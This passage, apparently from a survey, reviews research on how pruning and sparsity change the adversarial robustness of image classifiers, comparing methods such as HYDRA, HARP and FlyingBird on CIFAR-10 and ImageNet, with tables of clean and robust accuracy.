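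An attack that works properly can still favour large networks if it needs more steps to defeat them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that tests with a fixed amount of attack computation support only limited conclusions about size, because a stronger attack could change the ranking. AutoAttack reduces this risk, partly because one of its attacks uses no gradients. Wang and colleagues and Wu, Chen and colleagues both used AutoAttack, so the advantages of size they measured with it are unlikely to come from the zero-loss problem.

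## Measurements of robustness as networks are pruned

Pruned networks can be far smaller than the networks in the dense experiments. The smallest CIFAR-10 networks in the scaling studies had 6 million weights, while a ResNet-18 at 99 percent sparsity has about 110,000. The effect of pruning on robustness depends on how the network was trained. With ordinary training, robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 is close to zero even before pruning, so experiments on these networks use much smaller budgets or measure the distance from each image to the nearest adversarial example. Adversarially trained networks have robust accuracy at 8/255 before pruning, so experiments can measure how much of it they lose at that budget.

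### Networks with ordinary training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, pruned networks in rounds, removing the smallest third of the remaining weights and retraining each time. They measured accuracy under a one-step $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1, and the average $\ell_2$ distance an attack had to move an image to change its predicted class, counting misclassified images as zero. In two small MNIST networks and two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, both measures of robustness rose with sparsity up to a point and then fell. The fall could be sharp, especially in the $\ell_2$ distance, and could begin while clean accuracy was still intact.

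Guo and colleagues derived why sparsity can help a linear classifier against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but not $\ell_2$ attacks. A linear classifier takes the sign of $w \cdot x$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can shift this score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and an $\ell_2$ attack can shift it by $\varepsilon$ times the length of $w$. A hundred weights of 0.1 and 25 weights of 0.2 both give a vector of length 1, but their absolute values add up to 10 and 5 respectively. If both classifiers separate the classes by the same margin, the sparser one withstands $\ell_\infty$ attacks twice as large and gains nothing against $\ell_2$ attacks. The results on MNIST fit this analysis. Pruning linear classifiers raised their accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, while the $\ell_2$ distance shrank slightly from the first round.

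Guo and colleagues proved that setting random weights in a deep network to zero lowers an upper bound on its expected Lipschitz constant near an image. This is a weak reason to expect more robustness, because the distance to the decision boundary also depends on the gap between the class scores, which removing weights can shrink. In the extreme case, a network with no weights left has a Lipschitz constant of zero but cannot classify anything. Retraining can also enlarge the remaining weights, which can raise the bound again.

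At extreme sparsity, the two measures can give opposite results. Guo and colleagues tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks from an earlier study that two of them co-wrote. LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, was pruned to 98.21 percent sparsity, which left about 4,800 weights. It was less robust than its dense version by average $\ell_2$ distance (1.11 versus 1.39) but more robust by accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack (38 percent versus 27 percent). LeNet-5, a convolutional network pruned to 99.07 percent sparsity, was less robust than its dense version on both measures, with a distance of 1.74 versus 2.72 and accuracy under attack of 68 percent versus 79 percent.

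The linear case suggests an explanation for LeNet-300-100. If pruning leaves the output dependent on fewer pixels, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change every pixel a little, loses more than an $\ell_2$ attacker, who can concentrate on the pixels that matter. But the measures differ in more than the norm, since one is an accuracy at a single budget and the other is an average distance. A one-step attack can also miss adversarial examples that a longer search would find.

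Guo and colleagues also made the neurons' outputs sparse by adding a penalty during training, and robustness clearly rose and then fell as sparsity increased. In LeNet-300-100, accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack was 29 percent with 45 percent of the neurons feeding the last layer inactive, 40 percent with 76 percent inactive, and 21 percent with 95 percent inactive. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.0 and 98.3 percent.

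In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) used stronger attacks and covered three norms. They trained a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then repeatedly removed the smaller half of its remaining weights and retrained it. The $\ell_0$ attack in the table can change 120 pixels by any amount. The $\ell_2$ budget of 25 is the largest they tried.

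| Test | Dense | 50% sparsity | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.25/255 | 68.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.5/255 | 55.2% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 52.4% | 42.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 34.8% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| $\ell_2$, 25 | 21.6% | 24.3% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| $\ell_0$, 120 pixels | 33.9% | 37.2% | 33.2% | 24.2% | 13.4% |

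In this network, robustness clearly fell before clean accuracy did. At 93.75 percent sparsity, clean accuracy was slightly higher than in the dense network, while robust accuracy at 1/255 had dropped by more than half. Clean accuracy was still 82.4 percent at 98.4 percent sparsity. The small gains at 50 percent sparsity are less certain because Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images, though they averaged over five training runs.

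Pruning appears more damaging at larger perturbation budgets. At 93.75 percent sparsity, the pruned network kept 91 percent of the dense network's robust accuracy at 0.25/255, 78 percent at 0.5/255 and 45 percent at 1/255. Testing only the smallest budget could therefore make pruning look nearly harmless.

Robustness also depended on what was pruned. Merkle and colleagues found that some form of filter pruning left the network more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks than the dense one, even at high compression. LeNet-300-100 showed the opposite pattern, becoming less robust to $\ell_2$ attacks and more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so sparse networks were not consistently more robust under either norm.

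A flawed attack could produce a false decline of this kind. Lee and Chandrakasan found that attacks that follow the gradient of the loss can fail on very confident networks. If pruning makes a network less confident, the same attack starts to work, and measured robustness falls even if actual robustness has not changed. This could have affected the $\ell_\infty$ figures of Merkle and colleagues, whose attack follows this gradient. It is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because their $\ell_2$ and $\ell_0$ attacks use differences between class scores instead, and those figures fell by similar proportions.

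### Sparse networks with adversarial training

The best-known evidence that sparsity hurts robustness more than accuracy comes from an appendix to *HYDRA*. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained small VGG4 networks, which have 460,000 weights when dense, at several levels of sparsity. At 75 percent sparsity, networks trained against attacks of size 8/255 kept 74 percent of their dense robust accuracy, and those trained against attacks of size 2/255 kept 79 percent. Networks with ordinary training kept 92 percent of their dense clean accuracy. Both kinds of accuracy declined more slowly in larger networks, such as VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-4, but robust accuracy still declined faster than clean accuracy.

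Sehwag and colleagues trained each of these networks from scratch at its final sparsity, rather than pruning it in the usual sense. One curve comes from networks with adversarial training and the other from separate networks with ordinary training. The experiment therefore measures whether scarce weights hurt adversarial training more than ordinary training. The capacity explanation predicts roughly that they do, although sparse networks may also be harder to train adversarially. A VGG4 at 75 percent sparsity has about 115,000 weights, roughly as many as a ResNet-18 at 99 percent.

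HYDRA prunes a network after adversarial training. It gives every weight an importance score, adjusts the scores to reduce the adversarial loss while the weights stay fixed, keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and retrains them. On CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with removing the smallest weights, testing both with a 50-step attack of size 8/255. In the table, each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

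| Network and method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, HYDRA | 82.7 / 51.9 | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| VGG-16, smallest weights | 82.7 / 51.9 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| VGG-16, sparse from scratch | 82.7 / 51.9 | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |
| WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA | 85.6 / 57.2 | 83.7 / 55.2 | 82.7 / 54.2 | 75.6 / 47.3 |

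When networks were pruned with HYDRA, clean and robust accuracy fell by almost the same number of points. Between the dense network and 99 percent sparsity, the gap between them went from 30.8 to 31.5 points in VGG-16 and from 28.4 to 28.3 in WideResNet-28-4. But VGG-16 kept 89 percent of its dense clean accuracy and only 80 percent of its dense robust accuracy. Whether robustness fell first in VGG-16 therefore depends on whether the losses should be compared in points or as fractions of the dense values.

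Larger networks lost less robust accuracy at the same sparsity, as expected if the number of surviving weights matters. At 90 percent sparsity, WideResNet-28-10 lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy, while WideResNet-28-4, which has about one-sixth as many weights, lost between one and two points.

Results differed for training methods that come with a proof of robustness. They give a verified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a calculation proves that no perturbation within the budget succeeds, so a weak attack can't inflate it. Sehwag and colleagues tested two such methods on two small convolutional networks with a budget of 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 99 percent sparsity, clean accuracy fell by a larger fraction than verified accuracy in all four combinations of method and network. With one of the methods, the larger network's clean accuracy fell from 58.0 to 47.7 percent and its verified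 accuracy from 45.5 to 39.4 percent. This may be partly because sparse networks are easier to verify, in which case their real robustness could have fallen further than the proofs indicate.

### A benchmark of pruning methods

Most papers on adversarial pruning use their own networks, training and attacks, which makes their figures hard to compare. For their benchmark, Piras and colleagues reran the available methods on the same networks and tested the results with AutoAttack at 8/255. Five of the methods for unstructured pruning start from a dense, adversarially trained network, so the table gives their results as fractions of the dense network's accuracy. These methods are HYDRA, HARP, PwoA, RADMM and MAD. RADMM uses constrained optimisation to shrink less useful weights before removing the smallest, and MAD estimates each weight's effect on the adversarial loss. Each pair in the last three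 columns gives the fraction of clean accuracy kept, then the fraction of robust accuracy kept.

| Network and method | Dense accuracy (clean / robust) | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RADMM | 79.1% / 44.4% | 1.02 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 79.3% / 46.9% | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 1.03 / 0.92 | 1.03 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.92 |
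| ResNet-18, PwoA | 81.3% / 49.5% | 1.02 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.59 |
| ResNet-18, MAD | 80.3% / 43.5% | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| VGG-16, RADMM | 74.7% / 41.6% | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| VGG-16, HYDRA | 78.1% / 42.8% | 1.00 / 1.02 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.83 |
| VGG-16, HARP | 80.2% / 45.1% | 1.01 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| VGG-16, PwoA | 80.2% / 45.1% | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.34 |
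| VGG-16, MAD | 76.1% / 40.3% | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.57 / 0.64 |

At 99 percent sparsity, robust accuracy had fallen by a larger fraction than clean accuracy in nine of the ten cases, but by more percentage points in only five. With RADMM on VGG-16, for example, clean accuracy dropped by 17.0 points and robust accuracy by 10.3, although both kept nearly the same fraction of their values before pruning. MAD's figures are the least reliable because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on CIFAR-10, falling about 5 points short.

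Methods that prune before or during training have no dense network to compare with, but their results at 99 percent sparsity can be compared with those at 90 percent. FlyingBird, which removes weights and adds others back throughout training, kept 93 percent of its clean accuracy and 90 percent of its robust accuracy between these levels on ResNet-18. TwinRep, which trains each weight as a product of two numbers, kept 85 percent of its clean accuracy and 84 percent of its robust accuracy. In these networks, robust accuracy declined only slightly faster than clean accuracy.

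### Fractions or percentage points

Robustness can fall faster than accuracy as a fraction of its starting value even when both fall by the same number of percentage points. Suppose a dense network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and 50 of them under attack. After pruning, it classifies 70 correctly, and 40 of them under attack. Both scores have fallen by ten points, and there are still 30 images that the network classifies correctly but that can be successfully attacked. However, the network keeps 0.88 of its clean accuracy and only 0.80 of its robust accuracy.

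Pruning probably made some robust images vulnerable, even though the total number of vulnerable images stayed at 30. The images the pruned network gets wrong were probably already close to the decision boundary, and so already vulnerable. If ten of those are lost and the total stays at 30, ten images that used to be robust must have become vulnerable. Clean and robust accuracy would fall by the same number of points if all images moved closer to the boundary and similar numbers of them crossed each of two limits, a distance of zero and a distance equal to the attack budget.

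Another drawback of percentage points is that clean accuracy has further to fall. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10 percent with or without an attack. A network that falls to that level from 80 percent clean and 50 percent robust accuracy loses 70 points of clean accuracy and 40 of robust accuracy, whichever starts to fall first. Ordinary fractions of the starting accuracy have a related fault near this level. Sehwag and colleagues pruned networks by 99 percent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and some scored 19.6 percent on both measures, which is the share of the most common digit. One of them had started at 59.9 percent clean and 40.8 percent verified accuracy, so it appeared to keep 0.33 of its accuracy and 0.48 of its robustness, even though it no longer told digits apart.

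Subtracting the score of such a useless network before taking fractions removes this fault, because both measures then run from 1 for the dense network to 0 for complete collapse. This is the fairest way to decide whether clean or robust accuracy fails first. With this adjustment, HYDRA's VGG-16 in the experiments of Sehwag and colleagues keeps 0.87 of its clean accuracy and 0.76 of its robust accuracy at 99 percent sparsity, and the count in the benchmark remains nine out of ten. Points are still the better measure of how many images pruning affects. The evidence is strongest where points and adjusted fractions agree, as they do for PwoA on ResNet-18.

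### Where the curves bend

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth level of sparsity, a third architecture and repeated runs. Its method shifts the importance scores slightly in the most harmful direction while optimising them, so that the mask depends less on tiny differences between scores. This usually raised robust accuracy by up to two points. The table gives the paper's results for HARP and HYDRA without these shifts, again as fractions of clean and robust accuracy kept. The first six rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last two for ImageNet.

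| Network and method | 80% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.73 |
| VGG-16, HARP | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| VGG-16, HYDRA | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.74 |
| WideResNet-28-4, HARP | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.01 | 0.99 / 1.01 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
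| WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.84 |
| ResNet-50, HARP | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| ResNet-50, HYDRA | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.31 |

The ResNet-18 pruned with HYDRA is the clearest example of robustness falling before clean accuracy. Up to 99 percent sparsity, its clean accuracy stayed within about a point of the dense network's 81.6 percent, while its robust accuracy fell from 49.4 to 36.1 percent. WideResNet-28-4, by contrast, lost a little clean accuracy and almost no robustness up to 95 percent sparsity, and at 99 percent the two had fallen by similar fractions. At 99 percent it also had the highest robust accuracy of the three CIFAR-10 architectures, although it had the fewest weights left, about 61,000 compared with 110,000 in ResNet-18 and 150,000 in VGG-16.

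HARP's result at 99 percent sparsity is less certain than it appeared in the benchmark. At that sparsity, its ResNet-18 had 45.5 percent robust accuracy in the benchmark and 42.2 percent in the later experiments, though the dense networks were nearly identical. The benchmark network lost 4 points by 90 percent sparsity and no more by 99 percent, while the later one lost nothing by 90 percent and 7 points by 99 percent. Training details can evidently change both the size of the loss and the sparsity at which it begins.

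On CIFAR-10, most of these curves bend between 90 and 99 percent sparsity. Judging whether the bend is sudden requires comparing equal proportional reductions in the number of weights. HYDRA's ResNet-18 lost about 0.8 points of robust accuracy for each halving of its weights down to 90 percent sparsity, 3.8 points for the halving from 90 to 95 percent, and about 3 points per halving from there to 99 percent. Robustness therefore fell faster below a certain size but did not collapse suddenly, which is compatible with the gradual decline that the law of robustness predicts. However, these results cover only four levels of sparsity, so they could miss a sharper drop between 95 and 99 percent.

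On ImageNet the decline started at much lower sparsity. Both methods lost about 9 points of robust accuracy between 80 and 90 percent sparsity, a step that halves the remaining weights. Their largest loss of clean accuracy, about 14 points, came between 90 and 95 percent. A shortage of weights relative to data would produce an earlier decline, since ResNet-50 at 90 percent sparsity has about two weights for each of the 1.28 million training images, roughly the same ratio as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 99 percent.

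Training also differed between the two datasets. Piras, Zhao and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes through the data, but the ImageNet networks for only 25, with a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. In their experiments, HYDRA reached 33.3 percent clean and 16.4 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet at 95 percent sparsity. Sehwag and colleagues had reached 47.1 and 21.4 percent with the same architecture, although they tested with a weaker attack. They spent 90 passes on the pruning step alone, while Piras, Zhao and colleagues spent ten. Short training therefore probably explains some of the early decline on ImageNet.

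Accuracy begins to fall at even lower sparsity with structured pruning, but the percentages may not be comparable because the benchmark counts sparsity in whatever units a method removes. Removing 90 percent of a network's filters leaves about a tenth of a tenth of its weights, or 1 percent. PwoA's ResNet-18 had 76.4 percent clean and 28.6 percent robust accuracy after losing 90 percent of its filters, almost exactly its result after losing 99 percent of its individual weights. RADMM's results match just as closely, but HARP had lower robust accuracy with filter pruning (41.6 percent) than with weight pruning (45.5 percent).

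### How weak attacks distort the curves

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 adversarial pruning methods, only nine of which had been tested with AutoAttack. Where they could compare published figures from weaker attacks with their own, the published robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. That overstatement is as large as many of the losses that papers attribute to pruning.

If an attack overstated robustness equally at every sparsity, the curve would keep its shape. This seems to hold for HYDRA. Replacing the 50-step attack with AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the dense VGG-16 from 51.9 to 48.3 percent and that of the 95 percent sparse network from 48.7 to 44.8 percent, so the fraction kept after pruning changed only from 0.94 to 0.93. It may not hold for RobustBird, which finds lottery tickets early in adversarial training. Between 90 and 95 percent sparsity, the published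 robust accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 49.1 to 47.5 percent, but in the benchmark it rose from 43.4 to 44.6 percent. Piras and colleagues trained their own copies, so the attack may not be the only reason for the difference.

Even a strong attack measures robust accuracy at only one perturbation budget if that budget is fixed. Piras and colleagues also ran an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, which gives robust accuracy at every budget. HARP's networks were the most robust to small perturbations, FlyingBird's were usually the most robust near 8/255, and HYDRA's were the most robust to large ones. A ranking of pruning methods at 8/255 can therefore reverse at other budgets.

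### The claim that sparsity improves robustness

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about adversarially trained networks, that sparsity "will not hurt but improve robustness". Its theoretical argument extends Guo and colleagues'. The product of the layers' weight norms is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so weights closer to zero allow a smoother function. The argument has the same weakness as theirs, since small weights can also reduce the gap between class scores. Its definition of sparsity is also broad enough to include networks whose weights are small but not zero.

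Their strongest evidence comes from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. After they removed 90 percent of a ResNet-18's weights and retrained it adversarially, robust accuracy rose from 14.4 to 17.3 percent with clean accuracy almost unchanged. One possible reason is that the smaller network overfitted less, since robust overfitting can lower a dense network's robust accuracy by several points. A DenseNet-121 on the same data lost a point of robust accuracy at that sparsity.

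On CIFAR-10, their own figures set a limit to the claim. They searched for lottery tickets with adversarial training and tested them with a 100-step attack:

| Network | Dense | 80% sparsity | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 49.4% | 48.2% | 47.4% | 39.4% |
| VGG-16, robust accuracy | 44.7% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 40.1% |

Up to 90 percent sparsity, robustness stayed steady or fell slightly. The next halving of the remaining weights lowered robust accuracy by 8 points in ResNet-18 and 5 in VGG-16. Clean accuracy in VGG-16 also dropped at that step, from 78.9 to 68.5 percent. The masks may be part of the reason, because the search trained the network for only one pass through the data before each round of pruning. When Wang, Liao and colleagues pruned a much smaller DenseNet in a single step, it had already lost 7 points of robust accuracy at 90 percent sparsity.

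These results conflict less with the capacity explanation than the title suggests. A dense network with more weights than it needs can lose most of them without harm, and may even benefit. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) similarly reports that adversarial accuracy stays fairly stable up to 80 percent pruning if the network is retrained. Wang, Liao and colleagues also put the weights of pruned networks back into full-size networks and trained all the weights together. The best resulting ResNet-18 reached 50.3 percent robust accuracy, higher than the pruned networks or the original dense one, so restoring the missing weights still helped.

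### Transformers

Nearly all of these measurements are on convolutional networks. Piras, Zhao and colleagues included one vision transformer, which they believed was the first to be pruned for adversarial robustness. It had eight layers, was trained on CIFAR-10 and was pruned with HYDRA's method. At 20 percent sparsity it had 63.9 percent clean accuracy and 26.5 percent robust accuracy. At the highest sparsity they tried, which was no more than 60 percent, it had 63.0 percent clean and 24.7 percent robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell more than clean accuracy, both in percentage points and proportionally, but the differences are small and there is no dense baseline. The network still had at least 5 million weights, about a hundred per training image, so it was much larger than the convolutional networks were when they lost their robustness.

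## Comparisons at equal parameter count

Ordinary pruning makes a network both sparser and smaller, so a loss of robustness could come from either change. Take a layer that connects $k$ neurons to $k$ others and keeps a fraction $q$ of the $k^2$ possible weights. It has

$$s = qk^2$$

surviving weights. Pruning leaves the width $k$ alone, so $s$ falls in proportion to $q$. To make the layer sparser without losing weights, one has to widen it. A layer twice as wide has the same number of weights at 75 percent sparsity. Sparsity can't change on its own, because either the width or the number of weights has to change with it.

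If robustness depended only on the number of weights, $s$, networks with the same $s$ would be equally robust, whatever their width, mask or training. Many comparisons can't test this. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), for example, reports that networks at 80 percent sparsity withstood attacks better than dense ones on two image datasets, but the sparse networks had a fifth as many weights and were trained differently.

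### Widening a network without adding weights

In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) asked whether larger networks are more accurate because of their extra weights or their extra width. They widened a ResNet-18 and kept the number of trainable parameters at 11.7 million by fixing randomly chosen weights at zero before training. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet.

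| Filters in first layer | Weights if dense | Accuracy if dense | Sparsity at 11.7 million weights | Accuracy at 11.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.0% | 0% | 68.0% |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.1% | 49% | 69.6% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.2% | 74% | 70.0% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.9% | 87% | 70.7% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.9% | 94% | 70.5% |

Up to 87 percent sparsity, widening without adding weights gave at least nine tenths of the improvement from doing both. At 94 percent sparsity, accuracy fell on both training and test images. The method of widening also matters. When Golubeva and colleagues narrowed every other layer to offset widening the rest, accuracy barely improved.

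Extra width could help by letting a network represent more functions or by making it easier to train. In an MNIST network with one hidden layer, widening from 5 neurons to 80 or 160 while keeping 3,970 weights raised accuracy from about 90 to 96.3 percent. Widening also helped when the neurons were linear. Golubeva and colleagues take this as a sign that capacity isn't the only reason width helps, but the wider linear networks had more capacity too. Five linear neurons can only produce class scores that are combinations of five numbers, so they can't represent every linear classifier of ten digits.

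Golubeva and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the theory of very wide networks. A network with random initial weights defines a kernel, a measure of how similar it makes two inputs, and this kernel approaches a fixed limit as the width grows. For $d$ inputs, $k$ hidden ReLU neurons and a fraction $q$ of the weights in place, the mean squared distance from the limit is about

$$\frac{1}{4d}\left[\frac14\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt q}-1\right)^2 + \frac{d}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{\pi^2}\right)\right].$$

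Sparsity increases the first term and width reduces the second. The number of weights in this network is proportional to $qk$, and for a fixed $qk$ the distance is smallest near $q = \sqrt{qk/4d}$. For a network with as many weights as eight dense neurons have on MNIST, the smallest distance occurs with about 5 percent of the weights present and 160 neurons. Accuracy after training peaked at a similar width. *Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences* (2021) also found an intermediate optimum among networks with about 70,400 weights each. All of these results concern clean accuracy.

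Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) applied the same design to robustness in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*. They started with three small networks: a fully connected one with 128 hidden neurons, a VGG-11, and a ResNet-18 that had roughly 700,000 weights because its first layer had 16 filters instead of 64. They trained them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They widened the fully connected network in steps up to 32,768 neurons, where only 0.4 percent of the possible weights remained. In separate runs they deepened the networks instead, taking the fully connected network from one to eight hidden layers, VGG from 11 to 16 layers, and ResNet from 18 to 50.

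Timpl and colleagues then tested the networks' robustness in three ways. They added random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of 25 or 50 percent of the weight's size. They corrupted the test images with effects such as blur and fog. They also ran one single-step and three multi-step adversarial attacks. In all three tests, accuracy held steady or rose as the networks became wider and sparser, then fell at extreme sparsity. Accuracy on the worst-classified class did not fall earlier than average accuracy.

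Robustness declined only where clean accuracy also declined. Timpl and colleagues attribute this decline to loose connectivity between layers. VGG networks began to have trouble training when about 10 percent of their weights remained, while the other two types of network could be made sparser before this happened. The decline came at lower sparsity when networks were made deeper rather than wider. It also came at lower sparsity when a wide dense network was trained first and its smallest weights were then removed without retraining.

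Timpl and colleagues conclude that the drops in robustness reported for compressed networks are "due to a reduced network capacity rather than sparsity". The best support for this is the order in which robust and clean accuracy fell. When Merkle and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18, it lost more than half its robust accuracy under some attacks before its clean accuracy fell. Robustness did not fall first in networks that became sparser while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, as it should have if the zeros themselves were the cause.

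The experiment still doesn't fully support the conclusion. Width rose together with sparsity, so a benefit from width could have hidden some harm from sparsity. Because the number of weights never changed, the experiment supports capacity as the explanation only by ruling out sparsity, and pruning also changes where the weights are and how training proceeds. The networks had ordinary training, and Timpl and colleagues don't report the size of the attacks. Some of the gain under attack may reflect higher clean accuracy. Timpl and colleagues define capacity as the number of weights, so the initial rise in robustness needs another explanation.

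### Pruned networks and small dense networks

Comparing a pruned network with a small dense one of equal size tests whether parameter count alone determines robustness under adversarial training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, alternated adversarial training steps with steps that pull the weights towards a network with fewer filters. They removed the same share of whole filters from every layer, so the pruned network has the same architecture as a small dense one. The two can represent the same functions, so any difference between them must come from training.

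The table compares them under multi-step attacks. Weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes. Before pruning, the MNIST networks had about 800,000 weights and the CIFAR-10 networks were full ResNet-18s. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Weights | Small network trained from scratch | Large network pruned to that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13,000 | 11.4% / 11.4% | 97.3% / 92.2% |
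| MNIST | 50,000 | 11.4% / 11.4% | 98.3% / 93.9% |
| MNIST | 200,000 | 98.2% / 91.4% | 98.9% / 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44,000 | 57.2% / 34.4% | 64.2% / 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 175,000 | 71.2% / 42.5% | 71.8% / 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 700,000 | 77.4% / 45.0% | 78.9% / 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 million | 77.3% / 47.3% | 81.8% / 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 million | 82.7% / 49.3% | not pruned |

Bubeck and Sellke compared a jump in robustness on MNIST, near 200,000 parameters, with the $nd$ threshold. Ye and colleagues used the same family of networks as Mądry and colleagues and saw the same jump when training from scratch. But a network pruned to 13,000 weights was more robust than the one with 200,000 trained from scratch. Networks far below the jump can therefore be robust, and the jump marks the size at which adversarial training from scratch begins to find robust weights.

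Training the 13,000-weight network from scratch can find a robust solution, but it rarely does. Ye and colleagues combined seven ways of choosing the initial weights with three optimisers and ran each combination ten times. Only two combinations ever did better than giving every image the same label. In one of them, a single run succeeded, and accuracy averaged over the ten runs was 19.7 percent clean and 19.0 percent robust. The successful run must therefore have reached about 95 percent clean and 88 percent robust accuracy, close to some of the pruned networks.

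On CIFAR-10, where the small networks did train, pruning added between 0.4 and 3.6 points of robust accuracy. The size of the starting network made little difference. A network pruned to 44,000 weights reached 37.9 percent robust accuracy when it started with four times as many weights, and 38.0 percent when it started with 256 times as many. The smaller differences are uncertain, partly because Ye and colleagues used loss on the test images to choose which version of each network to report.

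Later work supports the view that the small networks' main problem was training. *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a search for lottery tickets in a small convolutional MNIST network. At 80 percent sparsity, the adversarially trained ticket gave every image the same label, although the same procedure worked with VGG-16. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the small network's limited capacity, but they also describe its training as unstable. Instability is the likelier cause, given how robust Ye and colleagues' pruned networks were.

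*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* compared pruned networks that kept their trained weights with networks of identical structure trained from random weights. With 90 percent of the filters removed, a ResNet-18 had 46.2 percent robust accuracy with inherited weights and 45.5 percent with random ones. For VGG-16, the figures were 41.2 and 42.4 percent. Wang, Liao and colleagues therefore found little or no benefit from inheriting weights after filter pruning, but found that it almost always helped with methods that let the structure vary. Their networks trained from random weights without collapsing, so inherited weights had less room to improve accuracy.

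The training method can also affect robustness in networks that are large enough to learn from scratch. *GRAPE* (2026) adds parts to a network in stages during adversarial training. One version ends with the same architecture as a ResNet-18 but is more robust than a ResNet-18 whose structure stayed fixed throughout training. Another version reached 56.9 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack, a relative gain of about 10 percent, with 21 percent fewer parameters and nearly the same computation per image.

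### Different masks with the same number of weights

When individual weights are pruned, two networks with equal $s$ may no longer be able to represent the same functions. *Sparsity Winning Twice* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gives the most useful comparison of such networks, testing many masks and a small dense network under the same adversarial training. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Every network except the last has about 1.1 million weights, the number left in a ResNet-18 at 90 percent sparsity.

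| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on training images | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | 77.1% | 46.8% | 59% | 1 |
| Random mask | 75.3% | 47.1% | 60% | 3.2 |
| Random mask with a quota for each layer | 81.1% | 49.7% | 64% | 5.8 |
| SynFlow | 81.2% | 50.1% | 63% | 6.4 |
| Removal of smallest weights after training | 78.0% | 49.3% | 65% | 4.3 |
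| FlyingBird | 79.6% | 51.0% | 68% | 5.8 |
| Dense ResNet-18, 11 million weights | 81.2% | 51.1% | 82% | 31.8 |

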